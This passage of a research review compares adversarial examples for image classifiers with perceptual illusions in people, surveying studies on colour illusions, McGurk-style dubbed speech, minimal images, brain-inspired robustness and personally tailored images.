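Their first test used pencil erasers of two colours under a single light. The optimiser chose the light and the colours to make the model's inferred colours as far as possible from the true ones. Because a computer rendered the scene, the true colours are known, and a viewer's answer can be judged right or wrong without comparing it to what other people see. Elsayed and colleagues had no such standard for their photographs.

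The researchers ran the optimiser from 30 random starts. Most runs ended in one of three kinds of picture, and the researchers picked six by hand, two of each kind. They recruited 60 people online, who reported the erasers' colours with a colour picker, and kept the 35 who passed the attention checks. Reported colours clustered tightly for the control pictures and varied widely for the six illusions.

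The optimiser had looked only for pictures that make the model wrong, yet people disagreed about the colours they saw. Chandra and colleagues explain the disagreement by people's different expectations about light and colour. The model has one fixed set of expectations, so a picture computed on it should fool viewers who share them, while others see the right colours. The attacker does not choose which viewers are fooled.

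The other illusions were tested less rigorously. In one, two tables that stand far apart look stacked. In another, a face seems to change its expression when the light moves to the opposite side. About 10 of the 100 runs for faces convinced the researchers, who were the only judges. They 3D-printed the best three faces and reproduced the effect with a flashlight. Runs most often failed because the model recovered the correct expression in unusual lighting more reliably than people do, so the optimiser passed over pictures that might have fooled a person.

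Each result took minutes to compute on one graphics processor. Chandra and colleagues had chosen not to use neural networks because evidence at the time suggested that images made with them influenced only hurried or heavily constrained viewers. Veerabadran later found biases in viewers who had unlimited time, which weakens that reason. But those biases were a few percentage points in forced choices, whereas people who see the dress describe different colours unprompted and remain puzzled by each other's answers.

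### Hearing what the lips say

In the *McGurk effect*, the lip movements people see change what they hear, even when they know about the trick. When the sound "baa" plays over a video of someone mouthing "vaa", people may hear "vaa" or "gaa". Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, asked how much everyday speech an attacker could make people mishear this way without changing the sound.

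They first tried pairs of sounds and lip movements on ten people. Vowels were hard to confuse, but ten consonants were vulnerable. They then drew 200 words from the 10,000 most common in a collection of novels, choosing frequent words more often, and found a vulnerable consonant in 147 of them. For each of these, they filmed the speaker mouthing the word with that consonant swapped, and laid the original sound over the video. Twenty new listeners wrote down what they heard, half the words with the video and half from sound alone. They got 24.8 percent of the words wrong with the video and 10.0 percent without it.

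The video raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points for 17 percent of the 200 words. That share is rough, because only about ten people watched each word and ten heard it. The standard error of a 30-point difference is then about 18 points, so chance probably pushed some words above the 30-point cutoff and kept others below it.

For a larger test using sentences, Guan and Valiant chose 32 short ones from *Little Women* that looked vulnerable and showed them to 1,306 people online, once each, with either the original or the altered video. After they dropped 112 people who had ignored the instructions, the error rate was 13.4 percent for the original videos and 32.8 percent for the altered ones. The altered video raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points for 23 of the sentences. The paper gives the size of the initial random sample as 300 in one place and 200 in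 another, so it is unclear whether those 23 make up 8 or 11.5 percent of it.

An attacker can also predict which words will work. A simple regression used which vulnerable consonants a word contains and where they occur, and its predictions correlated at 0.57 with the measured effect on words not used to fit it. When the predicted effect was above 30 points, the measured effect averaged 50 points.

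The attacker has much less control over what people hear instead. Some viewers of "I can't bear saints" wrote "I can't wear skates" and others wrote "I can't spare sink", so the attack is untargeted. Guan and Valiant also point out that a voice paired with mismatched lip movements is not close to anything people normally encounter, so their videos are not strictly the human counterpart of adversarial examples.

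### Words that change when they slow down

In 2018 a recording of the word "laurel" spread widely because about half of its listeners heard "yanny". Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant (2021), in *Beyond Laurel/Yanny*, looked for more such words among 10,000 common English ones, each spoken by 16 synthetic voices. They trained a network to compress recordings into 512 numbers and tracked how those numbers changed as a clip slowed to 0.6 times its normal speed. A winding path through the numbers suggested that people would also hear the clip differently as it slowed.

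They drew 200 clips, favouring winding paths, and collected 14,370 answers from 574 people. Eleven clips were compelling. After correcting for the biased draw, they estimate that at least 2 percent of the words have such a clip in at least one voice. A random draw of 200 would have included about four.

Slowing a recording can drastically change what people hear. When a recording of the word "bologna" was played at 0.9 of normal speed, 26 percent of listeners heard "bologna" and 3 percent heard "morning" or "good morning". At 0.6 of normal speed, nobody heard "bologna" and 77 percent heard "morning" or "good morning".

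If each answer takes six seconds at 12 dollars an hour, the 14,370 answers cost about 290 dollars, or 26 dollars for each of the 11 words. Estimating one person's pixel gradient at half strength would cost about 1,000 dollars. But the searchers could not choose the words or what people would hear in them.

### The smallest picture people can recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, searched natural photographs for the smallest pieces that people can still recognise. They began with a whole object. If at least half of the participants recognised it, the researchers tested slightly smaller crops and slightly blurrier copies, and kept reducing any that people recognised. A *minimal image* is one that people recognise even though they can't recognise any slightly reduced version of it. Some are only about 10 pixels on a side.

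On average, recognition fell by 71 percentage points between a minimal image and the reduced version of it that people recognized least, so the usual drop may be smaller.

An attacker needs a gradient to choose among 150,000 directions that each matter very little. A minimal image can be changed in only a few ways, such as trimming one corner or lowering the resolution, so the experimenter can try them all. According to Ullman and colleagues, every remaining feature is essential at this size, so a viewer cannot make up for losing one. The effect is also large enough to measure with few answers. If recognition falls from 90 to 20 percent, ten answers per picture give a difference more than four times its standard error, whereas detecting a one-point difference takes 20,000 answers per picture.

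Someone who has recognised an eagle in one crop will tend to see it in the next, so the experimenter has to show the crops in each series to different people. The drop in recognition is therefore measured across a group, and each person's own drop may be even sharper and come at a slightly different crop size.

Ullman and colleagues also tested computer models on the same minimal images and their reduced versions, and found a drop of only 14 points. They concluded that human vision uses features that the models lack. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, objected that the crops had been chosen for people. When they ran a similar search on a neural network, its probability for the correct label fell by 99 points, even on the reduced crop where it did best. Evidently both people and networks have sharp drops,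 but on different crops.

Networks also have sharp changes in recognition where people do not. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) used networks to classify every square crop of several fixed sizes from 500 photographs. When the crop shrank by two pixels, a ResNet's answer changed between right and wrong for almost 8 percent of crops one fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side. The same happened for almost 2 percent of crops four fifths as wide, which show nearly the whole scene. People can hardly tell such pairs apart.

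The search took 40 processor-minutes per photograph. At two seconds per crop, a person would need about 71 hours to judge every crop of the smaller size alone in a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels.

### Between a duck and a rabbit

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, produced 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit, modeled on the old drawing that looks like either animal. An image generator converts a written prompt into a list of numbers and follows those. The researchers blended the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70 percent rabbit, and varied how strictly the generator followed the blend.

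Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and pressed "duck" or "rabbit". Eight image classifiers judged the same pictures, and Hu and colleagues converted their probabilities into simulated button presses. They then found the proportion at which each observer gave the two answers equally often.

People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" when the blend reached 47 to 49 percent rabbit, depending on the generator's setting. Every classifier switched earlier at every setting, at 36 to 46 percent. On a picture just above 46 percent rabbit, people would lean towards "duck" and the classifiers towards "rabbit".

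This does not show that people are more accurate, because the generator's numbers define the midpoint and the pictures in the middle have no correct label. Some of the classifiers' bias may come from their label list, which has three kinds of rabbit but only two of duck. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, people were again closer to the midpoint, but the classifiers' bias was smaller.

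Near the boundary, people's answers change fast. At a middle setting, one more percentage point of rabbit in the blend raised "rabbit" answers by about 6 points among people and by 7 to 9 among the classifiers. The gap between people and the lowest classifier figure is doubtful, since many of the published confidence intervals for this measure do not contain their own estimates.

A slight change can thus alter what people see in a picture that is already half one thing and half another, whereas a classifier can be fooled starting from an ordinary photograph that it labels correctly and with high confidence. A change in the blend also isn't a small perturbation in the usual sense, because the generator redraws the whole picture.

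### What the attacker gives up

None of these teams needed a person's gradient. They used a theory of perception, a network trained on sound or a list of vulnerable consonants to decide where to look, and needed people's answers mainly to confirm what they found. Only the search for minimal images required people at every step, and each step had a large effect.

The savings come with a loss of control, which the table sets beside Gaziv's altered photographs.

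| Material | Can the attacker choose the starting point? | Can the attacker choose the wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour illusions | No, the optimiser picks the scene | No, viewers disagree |
| Dubbed speech | Only if it contains a vulnerable consonant | Rarely, mishearings vary |
| Slowed words | No, about 2 percent of words are known to work | No, the recording determines it |
| Minimal images | Yes, any object people recognise | No, people just fail to recognise it |
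| Duck–rabbit blends | No, the generator draws the picture | No answer is wrong |
| Gaziv's photographs, budget of 30 | Yes | Yes, with about 60 percent success |

Classifiers also become easier to fool when the size of the change is not limited. With fooling images, such as the abstract pattern that a network classifies as a bagel, the attacker chooses the classifier's answer. Removing the limit makes people much easier to mislead, but it doesn't give an attacker as much control over what they see.

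The dubbed videos come closest to a practical attack, because the attacker needs only a screen that the listeners can see. Guan and Valiant give the example of instructions to emergency crews. Such a video could make a crew mishear an order, but the attacker could not reliably make them hear a particular false one.

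## Why do people resist perturbations that fool ordinary classifiers?

Adversarial images computed on ordinary networks usually fool other networks, but they shift people's answers by only a few percentage points. Images computed on robust surrogates affect people more, though fooling a person still takes about twice the perturbation needed to fool a second copy of the surrogate. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

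### Hidden gradients

People may look robust only because no attacker can compute the gradient of their answers. Machine learning has a precedent for this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, nearly all of which their inventors had presented as secure against white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls *obfuscated gradients*. The classifier was still easy to fool, but its gradient no longer led the attacker to an image that would fool it. Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences hide a gradient, and a way round each:

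- Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs this step normally on the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats it as if it had left the image unchanged. The approximation works because the processed image is close to the original.
- Some alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs from run to run. The attacker averages it over many runs.
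- Some put the image through a long loop of computation, in which the derivatives shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, and can then skip the loop.

These attacks cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0 and 9 percent, within the perturbation limits the defenders had set. The seventh kept 55 percent. The other two defences trained on attacked images and did not hide their gradients, and the better of them kept 47 percent on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

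Attack results can also reveal hidden gradients. An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step, an attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. If any of these fails to hold for a defence, the attack is probably failing because it lacks a good gradient.

Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, so these checks are mostly unavailable. But the experiments on people resemble cases where a defence fails once the attacker approximates its gradient better. Targeted images made with Gaziv's ordinary network had no effect on people, while those made with a robust network of the same design often worked. An experimenter who had tested only the ordinary network might have concluded that people were immune to such images.

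Hidden gradients can't be the whole explanation, though, because they don't protect against transfer. Athalye and colleagues note that black-box attacks often beat white-box ones on defences that hide gradients. More than half the time, Elsayed's images fooled networks that hadn't been used to make them. If hidden gradients were the only difference between people and those networks, the same images should have fooled people about as often.

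### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to *non-robust features*. These are patterns in photographs that predict the label very well, but that people can't make sense of and a slight change to the pixels can destroy. Training pushes a network only towards correct labels, so nothing in training favours the patterns that people notice. An attack on a photograph of a bird then adds faint patterns that normally go with, say, bicycles.

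The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses birds and bicycles to illustrate the main experiment. The researchers alter pictures of birds until a network classifies them as bicycles, label them "bicycle", and do the reverse with pictures of bicycles. To a person, every label is wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures does well on ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, so the perturbations must contain something that real birds and bicycles also have. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that in one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each target class at random. The original object is then unrelated to the label, and the network can learn only from the non-robust features in the perturbations.

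Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset of images that keep only the robust features. A network trained on it in the ordinary way gained some resistance to attack.

This explanation accounts for transfer, because networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar patterns. It also accounts for human resistance if people make little use of those patterns. Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. There is little reason to expect such examples to fool another network, let alone a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, because a network should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone.

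*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people should be slightly sensitive to the perturbations, as Veerabadran's participants were.

The explanation leaves open why people make so little use of patterns that predict labels so well. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kim and colleagues that the human visual pathway filters out the signal in the perturbation.

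### Filters in the eye and early visual cortex

If the visual system contains such a filter, a network with a copy of it should be harder to fool.

One possible reason is that the retina samples the view unevenly, which Elsayed's team imitated with a layer of blur. Another is that cells at any given distance from the centre of gaze differ in the size of their *receptive fields*, the patches of the view to which they respond. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues built a model of each mechanism in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The retinal model resamples the picture around a point of fixation. The cortical model takes four crops around that point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 by 40 and gives each to its own branch of the network. Both models average their outputs over five fixation points.

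At budgets up to 0.02, or about 5/255, the retinal and cortical models kept between 0 and 30 percentage points more accuracy than the best comparison network, depending on the attack. At larger budgets there was no real difference. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training worked better than either model, and every network without it fell to about zero accuracy at 0.05. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the retinal model did slightly better than the comparison networks, while the cortical model did about 5 points worse than the best of them. Vuyyuru and colleagues also checked for hidden gradients and found that attacks with many steps did at least as much damage as single-step ones, white-box attacks did more damage than transfer attacks, and an attack with a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero.

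The retinal model's robustness seems to come from its uneven sampling, because a version that shrank and enlarged the picture evenly was less robust than the best comparison network. Vuyyuru and colleagues speculate that uneven sampling makes the network rely more on large-scale features, which are harder to change with a small perturbation.

Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), modelled the next major stage, the primary visual cortex (V1). They first compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks whose internal responses better predicted the neurons' firing tended to be harder to fool, with a correlation of 0.85.

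They then replaced the first layers of a ResNet-50 with a fixed model of V1. It has 512 sets of filters, each responding to stripes or edges of a particular angle and width. The model also adds random noise to every response, because real neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same picture. The variance of the noise is about equal to the average response, as it is in real neurons. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The third row is calculated from the published differences.

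| Version of ResNet-50 | Unaltered photographs | Small white-box attacks | Blur, noise, weather and similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| With simulated V1 but no random noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

Most of the protection against attacks depends on the noise, which may only be hiding the gradient. To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples at every step of the attack. They also switched the noise off during the attack, and the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers rely on steadier features.

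*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) offers a geometrical explanation of how noise protects against perturbations. With noise, one picture produces a cloud of possible responses instead of a single point. A small perturbation shifts the cloud only slightly, so the clouds for the altered and unaltered pictures overlap and the later layers can hardly treat them differently. More noise increases the overlap, but it also blurs the differences between objects, which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The paper found that noise also protects networks trained on sound.

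The attacks in the table are very weak. Their per-pixel limits range from 1/1020 to 1/255, so they change a pixel value by at most one step of an ordinary image file. Su and Kempe (2022), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 model in front of a small network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the more usual limit of 8/255. It kept 9.5 percent accuracy under PGD, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while adversarial training kept 31.5 percent. The small network and tiny pictures may have put the V1 model at a disadvantage. But on the same test, a standard mathematical filter not based on monkey data, combined with plain random noise, kept up to 24.8 percent. A gain from a brain-like component is therefore weak evidence that the brain gets its robustness in the same way.

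The newest of these models copies the retina's *gap junctions*, which are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel. Current flowing between neighbours smooths the picture before it reaches a network. On grey versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, three networks behind this filter kept 44, 48 and 68 percent accuracy under PGD. Networks behind simpler filters, such as JPEG compression, kept about 10 percent. When the researchers also trained the networks on noisy pictures, accuracy rose to between 69 and 85 percent.

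These results show signs of a hidden gradient. After training on noisy pictures, the ResNet-50 kept 83 percent accuracy under PGD but only 76 percent under the one-step attack, even though PGD is the stronger attack. Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it. Attacks that used those gradients succeeded, and the perturbations looked like those that fool an unprotected network. They conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

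They suggest that people may actually have this protection, since the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker can do without those signals if they have a model of the retina through which they can compute gradients, such as Elsayed's layer.

None of these models comes near human performance. With perturbations of 16/255, people with unlimited time still name the original object with few errors, whereas the V1 model falls to chance accuracy at 8/255.

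### Longer looks, eye movements and feedback

People can look at a picture several times, whereas a standard image network processes it once. Each eye movement brings a different part of the picture to the centre of gaze, so a perturbation has to fool the viewer from several positions. A longer look also leaves time for feedback within the visual system, which might correct a wrong first impression.

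Vuyyuru's team concluded that applying a network to different regions of a picture does not by itself improve robustness. One of their comparison networks averaged its answers over several regions but sampled them evenly, and it was consistently less robust than the retinal model, which samples unevenly.

For people, the most direct evidence is Gaziv's finding that disruption was about the same whether a picture was shown for 100 or 800 milliseconds. People take roughly 200 milliseconds to begin an eye movement, so they see a 100-millisecond picture from one position, while 800 milliseconds leaves time for two or three movements and plenty of feedback. Neither the eye movements nor the feedback noticeably reduced the disruption.

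This counts against viewing time as a general defence, but Gaziv's images don't test the idea well. They came from a robust network at a perturbation budget of 20, which is enough to draw parts of a different animal into the photograph. If an altered dog has some of the features of a fish, a longer look will only confirm them. A fairer test would use images that mislead people at a glance but still show the original object to anyone who studies them.

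Elsayed's images come closer to that description, because people with ample time generally gave the original label. But with no time limit, Veerabadran's participants still made slightly more errors on altered photographs than on the controls. A longer look may help viewers resist, but it can't explain why flashed images already affected people so much less than they affected networks.

The role of feedback is harder to isolate. A mask that cuts feedback short also leaves the observer with less information about the picture, so extra errors under a mask could come from the reduced feedback or from the missing information.

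### Sensitive neurons and steady answers

All of these explanations assume that human vision is more stable than an artificial network's. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested that assumption by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each site is the patch of tissue around one electrode, so a recording can include several neurons.

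Guo and colleagues began with a robust ResNet-50 and added weights to predict how strongly each recording site would respond to a picture. For each site, they used PGD to find the small change to the picture that the model predicted would raise or lower the response most. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, in sessions of about five hours. Over six days, they retrained the model after each session on the new recordings and used it to compute the next day's pictures. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the perturbations from the last day changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as those from the second day.

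To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers divided the change in each response by the spread of that site's or unit's responses to unaltered pictures. By this measure, the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The monkey's sites may be more sensitive than this measure suggests, because the attack on them relied on an approximate model, while the attack on the network units used their exact gradients.

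Each site responds more strongly to some categories than to others, for example more to one kind of object than to dogs, but small changes to a picture can also override this preference. Across 17 sites, an ℓ2 change of about 4 was enough on average to make a picture from a site's least preferred category excite it as much as pictures from its most preferred category. With a budget of 10, such pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the most preferred category. The altered pictures usually didn't look like they belonged to that category.

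Fifty people also judged whether two pictures, shown one after the other, were identical. At a budget of 1 they were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the monkey's neurons were responding to changes that people could barely detect, if at all.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. Object recognition may only seem robust because nobody has yet attacked it with an equally well-fitted model. Alternatively, some mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole population of neurons or in an area that receives their signals.

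Simple averaging could do part of the correcting. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 sites, each sensitive to a different, unrelated direction of change in the picture. If responses are roughly linear, a perturbation aimed at one site shifts the average by a hundredth as much as it shifts that site. The best perturbation of the same size aimed at the average shifts it by a tenth as much as the first perturbation shifts its target site. A real change of object shifts many sites together, so its effect survives averaging.

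This can't be the whole answer, because artificial networks also combine the signals of many units before they choose a label, and even robust ones lose a sizeable share of their accuracy under attack. Averaging also protects less if many neurons share the same sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately and did not measure how much these directions are shared.

The perturbation sizes are consistent with some correction. An ℓ2 change of about 4 overturned the average site's preference, while Gaziv's observers began to respond as the attacker intended only at about 9. But some of that gap may reflect a weaker attack on people, because Guo's model had learned from the sites it attacked, while Gaziv's network had learned nothing from the people it was tested on.

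### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this resistance has a limit, because any classifier that sometimes errs on pictures with random noise must also misclassify pictures very close to most of the noisy ones.

The simplest case is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a photograph, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is then

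d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share μ of the area lies. For an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, a typical noisy version is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. As with the panda, random changes mostly cancel out in the sum, while an attacker's matched changes add up.

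Ford and colleagues found that the formula also predicts about how far away the nearest known errors of neural networks are, even though these networks are not weighted sums. In one test, they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network classified 0.1 percent of the noisy versions as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189.

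A theorem shows that, for any classifier with error rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within a distance −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A weighted-sum classifier keeps the errors as far away as possible, so it is the best case for the defender.

Random noise with an ℓ2 size of 30 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph corresponds to a σ of about 0.077. If a person misread 1 percent of the noisy versions, half of all the noisy versions would lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.18 of one that the person misreads. If they misread only one version in 10^100, that distance would still be at most 1.65, which is less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white. No experiment could detect errors that rare, so good performance in noise can't rule them out.

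The argument applies to people only under several assumptions. Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes the correct label, which is reasonable for light noise but doubtful once the noise hides the object. The theorem guarantees nearby errors only for the noisy pictures. Extending it to the clean photograph requires a roughly flat boundary between answers, which they checked for networks but not for people.

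The most important assumption is that errors are tied to particular pictures. A fixed classifier that misreads one noise pattern will misread it every time. People also have lapses, which can happen on any picture. Gaziv's observers erred almost as often on unaltered photographs as on noisy ones, so the noise did not cause most of their errors. If an observer's only errors are lapses, there is no region of consistently misread pictures for an attacker to find.

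An experimenter could separate the two kinds of error by showing one person the same noise patterns several times. If some patterns misled the person nearly every time, the theorem would apply, and tiny changes would make the person misread many noisy pictures they had read correctly. If the person misread different patterns each time, the theorem would give no reason to expect adversarial examples at that level of noise.

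## Do differences between people make one person harder or easier to target?

Two of Reznik's participants who judged the same ambiguous picture agreed only 81 percent of the time, but most explanations of why people resist adversarial examples don't account for differences between people. These differences could make a person harder or easier to target.

Differences between people protect them if an image fitted to one person relies on that person's quirks, because other people do not share them. An attacker who has tested one volunteer for hours may then have learned little about anyone else. But differences could also make one person easier to target with a model of that person, which might find changes that fool only them. An attacker working from an average over many people would miss those changes because averaging smooths out individual quirks.

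Differences between people can make one person harder to target with an image made for others, and can also increase the gain from fitting an image to that person. Suppose people judge pictures by a weighted sum of pixel values, and each person's set of weights, or template, combines a shared part with an unrelated personal part, so that any two templates correlate at ρ. A small change that follows one person's template has the greatest possible effect on that person and a share ρ of that effect on anyone else. A change that follows the average template of a large group achieves a share √ρ on everyone. If ρ is 0.8, an image fitted to a stranger has 80 percent of the greatest possible effect and the group image has 89 percent, so fitting the image to the target gains little. If ρ is 0.2, the figures are 20 and 45 percent, and an image fitted to the target has more than twice the effect of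 the group image.

An attacker therefore needs to know how much people share, and how many answers it takes to learn the rest.

### Digits that people read in two ways

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came closest to testing this directly. They trained five classifiers on MNIST digits and a diffusion model that generates a digit from random noise in 50 steps. At each step, they used the gradient of a loss to adjust the picture so that it ended up on the boundary between two digits, such as 3 and 7.

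One version of the loss made a single classifier give both digits equal probability. The other used two classifiers:

L = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for the ten digits. The target q₁ puts its weight on "3" and q₂ puts its weight on "7", and H measures the mismatch between each classifier's probabilities and its target. The loss is small only when the first classifier assigns high probability to 3 and the second assigns high probability to 7.

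Pictures made this way can look like noise to people. Wei and colleagues therefore asked 400 people whether each picture showed a digit. They trained a network on the answers of the 276 who passed an attention check, and used it to keep later pictures recognisable.

The researchers then ran another 400 online sessions of 500 trials each, in which people named the digit with no time limit. They dropped 154 participants who had misread too many ordinary digits. The remaining 246 people gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

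For nearly 80 percent of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. How often the images divided people depended on the pair of digits. More than 35 percent of the images between 4 and 9 did, but fewer than 3 percent of those between 7 and 8. The test for a divided image was loose, since the less popular digit needed only 10 percent of the answers, which one of six viewers could provide.

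### What a model of one person adds

To predict the answers, Wei and colleagues trained the classifiers further on the whole group's answers, which made them about 20 percentage points more accurate than after training on MNIST alone. They then trained a separate copy of this group model for each person, on a mixture of that person's answers, the group's answers and ordinary digits. The personal models were about 5 points more accurate than the group model at predicting their own person's answers. Accuracy rose for 241 of the 246 people and fell slightly for the other five.

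The group's answers therefore helped about four times as much as the individual's, but neither figure is a clean measure. Some of the 20 points probably came from showing the classifiers odd, generated digits that were new to them. The 5 points may understate personal differences, because each personal model learned from fewer than 400 of that person's answers. The 5 points may also include habits unrelated to vision. The answer buttons never moved, so a person who tends to press "1" when in doubt is easier to predict even if they see the same thing as everybody else.

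The personal models gained most on images that divided the group. This fits Reznik's finding that people differ mainly on pictures they find unclear. When participants called themselves certain, the majority view of the others predicted their choice about 93 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent over all trials.

The pattern also holds for other kinds of pictures. Wei and colleagues repeated the exercise with generated pictures from the nine categories that Gaziv's team had used. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), Deng, Zhang and colleagues made 1,678 faces with expressions between two emotions, such as anger and fear. They showed each face for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among six emotions. They kept 66 of their 100 participants, who had given 22,450 answers. The table shows how many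 points of accuracy each stage of training added.

| Pictures | Classifier | Gain from the group's answers | Further gain from the person's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Five types, overall | about 20 | about 5 |
| Nine object categories | Based on CLIP | about 4 | about 2 |
| Facial expressions | CLIP | 5 | 2.5 |
| Facial expressions | DAN | 14 | 3.5 |
| Facial expressions | ResEmoNet | 35 | 1 |

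The gain from the group's answers varies widely, probably in part because some classifiers started further from human judgment than others. The gain from the person's own answers stays between 1 and 5 points.

That might be nearly all of the possible gain, or only a small part of it. Even a perfect model could not fully predict a person who calls the same face angry today and afraid tomorrow. To find the limit, experimenters would have to show each person the same pictures twice and report how often the answers match, which neither team did. Reznik and colleagues did repeat some pictures, but only to exclude careless participants.

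### Making two people disagree

An attack has to change people's answers as well as predict them. Wei and colleagues also used their personal models to steer people, which Deng and colleagues did not attempt. Wei's team brought 18 people into the lab in groups of three and paired each person with the other two in their group, making 18 pairs. The researchers tuned a model to each person's answers on about 500 digits from the first experiment.

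They then generated about 180 new digits for each pair, steering one person's model towards one digit and the other person's towards another. Each person judged the images for both of their pairs, about 360 in all.

The researchers counted a success when the two people gave the two intended digits, one each, even if each gave the digit meant for the other. Successes were about 3 percentage points more common with the new images than with the first-round images, which were not made for these pairs. Among the successes, the share in which each person gave the digit meant for them rose by about 12 percentage points.

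If an image isn't tailored to either viewer, a split between them should go the intended way about half the time. If the share started at 50 percent, it rose to about 62 percent, so nearly four splits in ten still went the wrong way. A small influence on each person is enough to produce this. Suppose each person independently has a 56 percent chance of giving the digit meant for them and a 44 percent chance of giving the other. Both give the intended digit in 31 percent of cases and both give the other in 19 percent, so 62 percent of the splits go as intended. In that case, the personal models raised each person's chance of giving the intended digit by about 6 percentage points on an image that was otherwise a toss-up. Alternatively, a few images may have split people reliably while the rest had no effect. Each person saw each image about once, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

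The experiment also leaves out much of what makes an adversarial example difficult to produce. The generator built every digit from noise and aimed for the boundary between two readings, so the attacker did not have to overturn a clear original or keep the change small. A slight change that can sway someone who is already unsure may have no effect on someone who sees an obvious 3.

A harder test would start with a digit that one person reads as a 3 every time. The attacker would use a model of that person to change the image, within a fixed limit, until the person answers 8 while other people still answer 3. Nobody appears to have done this. Wei and colleagues also did not show one pair of people the images made for another pair, which would test how much the effect depends on whose model the attacker used.

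Tuning the group model to one person took 500 answers. At two seconds a trial and 12 dollars an hour, those take 17 minutes and cost about 3.30 dollars. But the personal models also relied on 400,000 earlier trials, half of them for judging whether pictures were digits. At the same rates, those trials would cost about 2,700 dollars. An attacker would pay for them only once and could then tune the group model to any number of people.

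### Pictures fitted to one person's brain

Brain scans provide far more data about one person than 500 button presses do. In *NeuroVolve* (2025, revised 2026), Chen, Jamison and colleagues used scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. For each person, they trained a network to predict how strongly parts of the visual brain would respond to a picture.

They represented the content of each picture as 12,288 numbers. Starting from a photograph, they changed these numbers over 300 gradient steps to raise the predicted response of one brain region, then used an image generator to turn the result into a new picture. They used the same 1,000 starting photographs for every person and each of six regions. They then used a second model, which was not part of the search, to select the 50 pictures with the highest predicted response.

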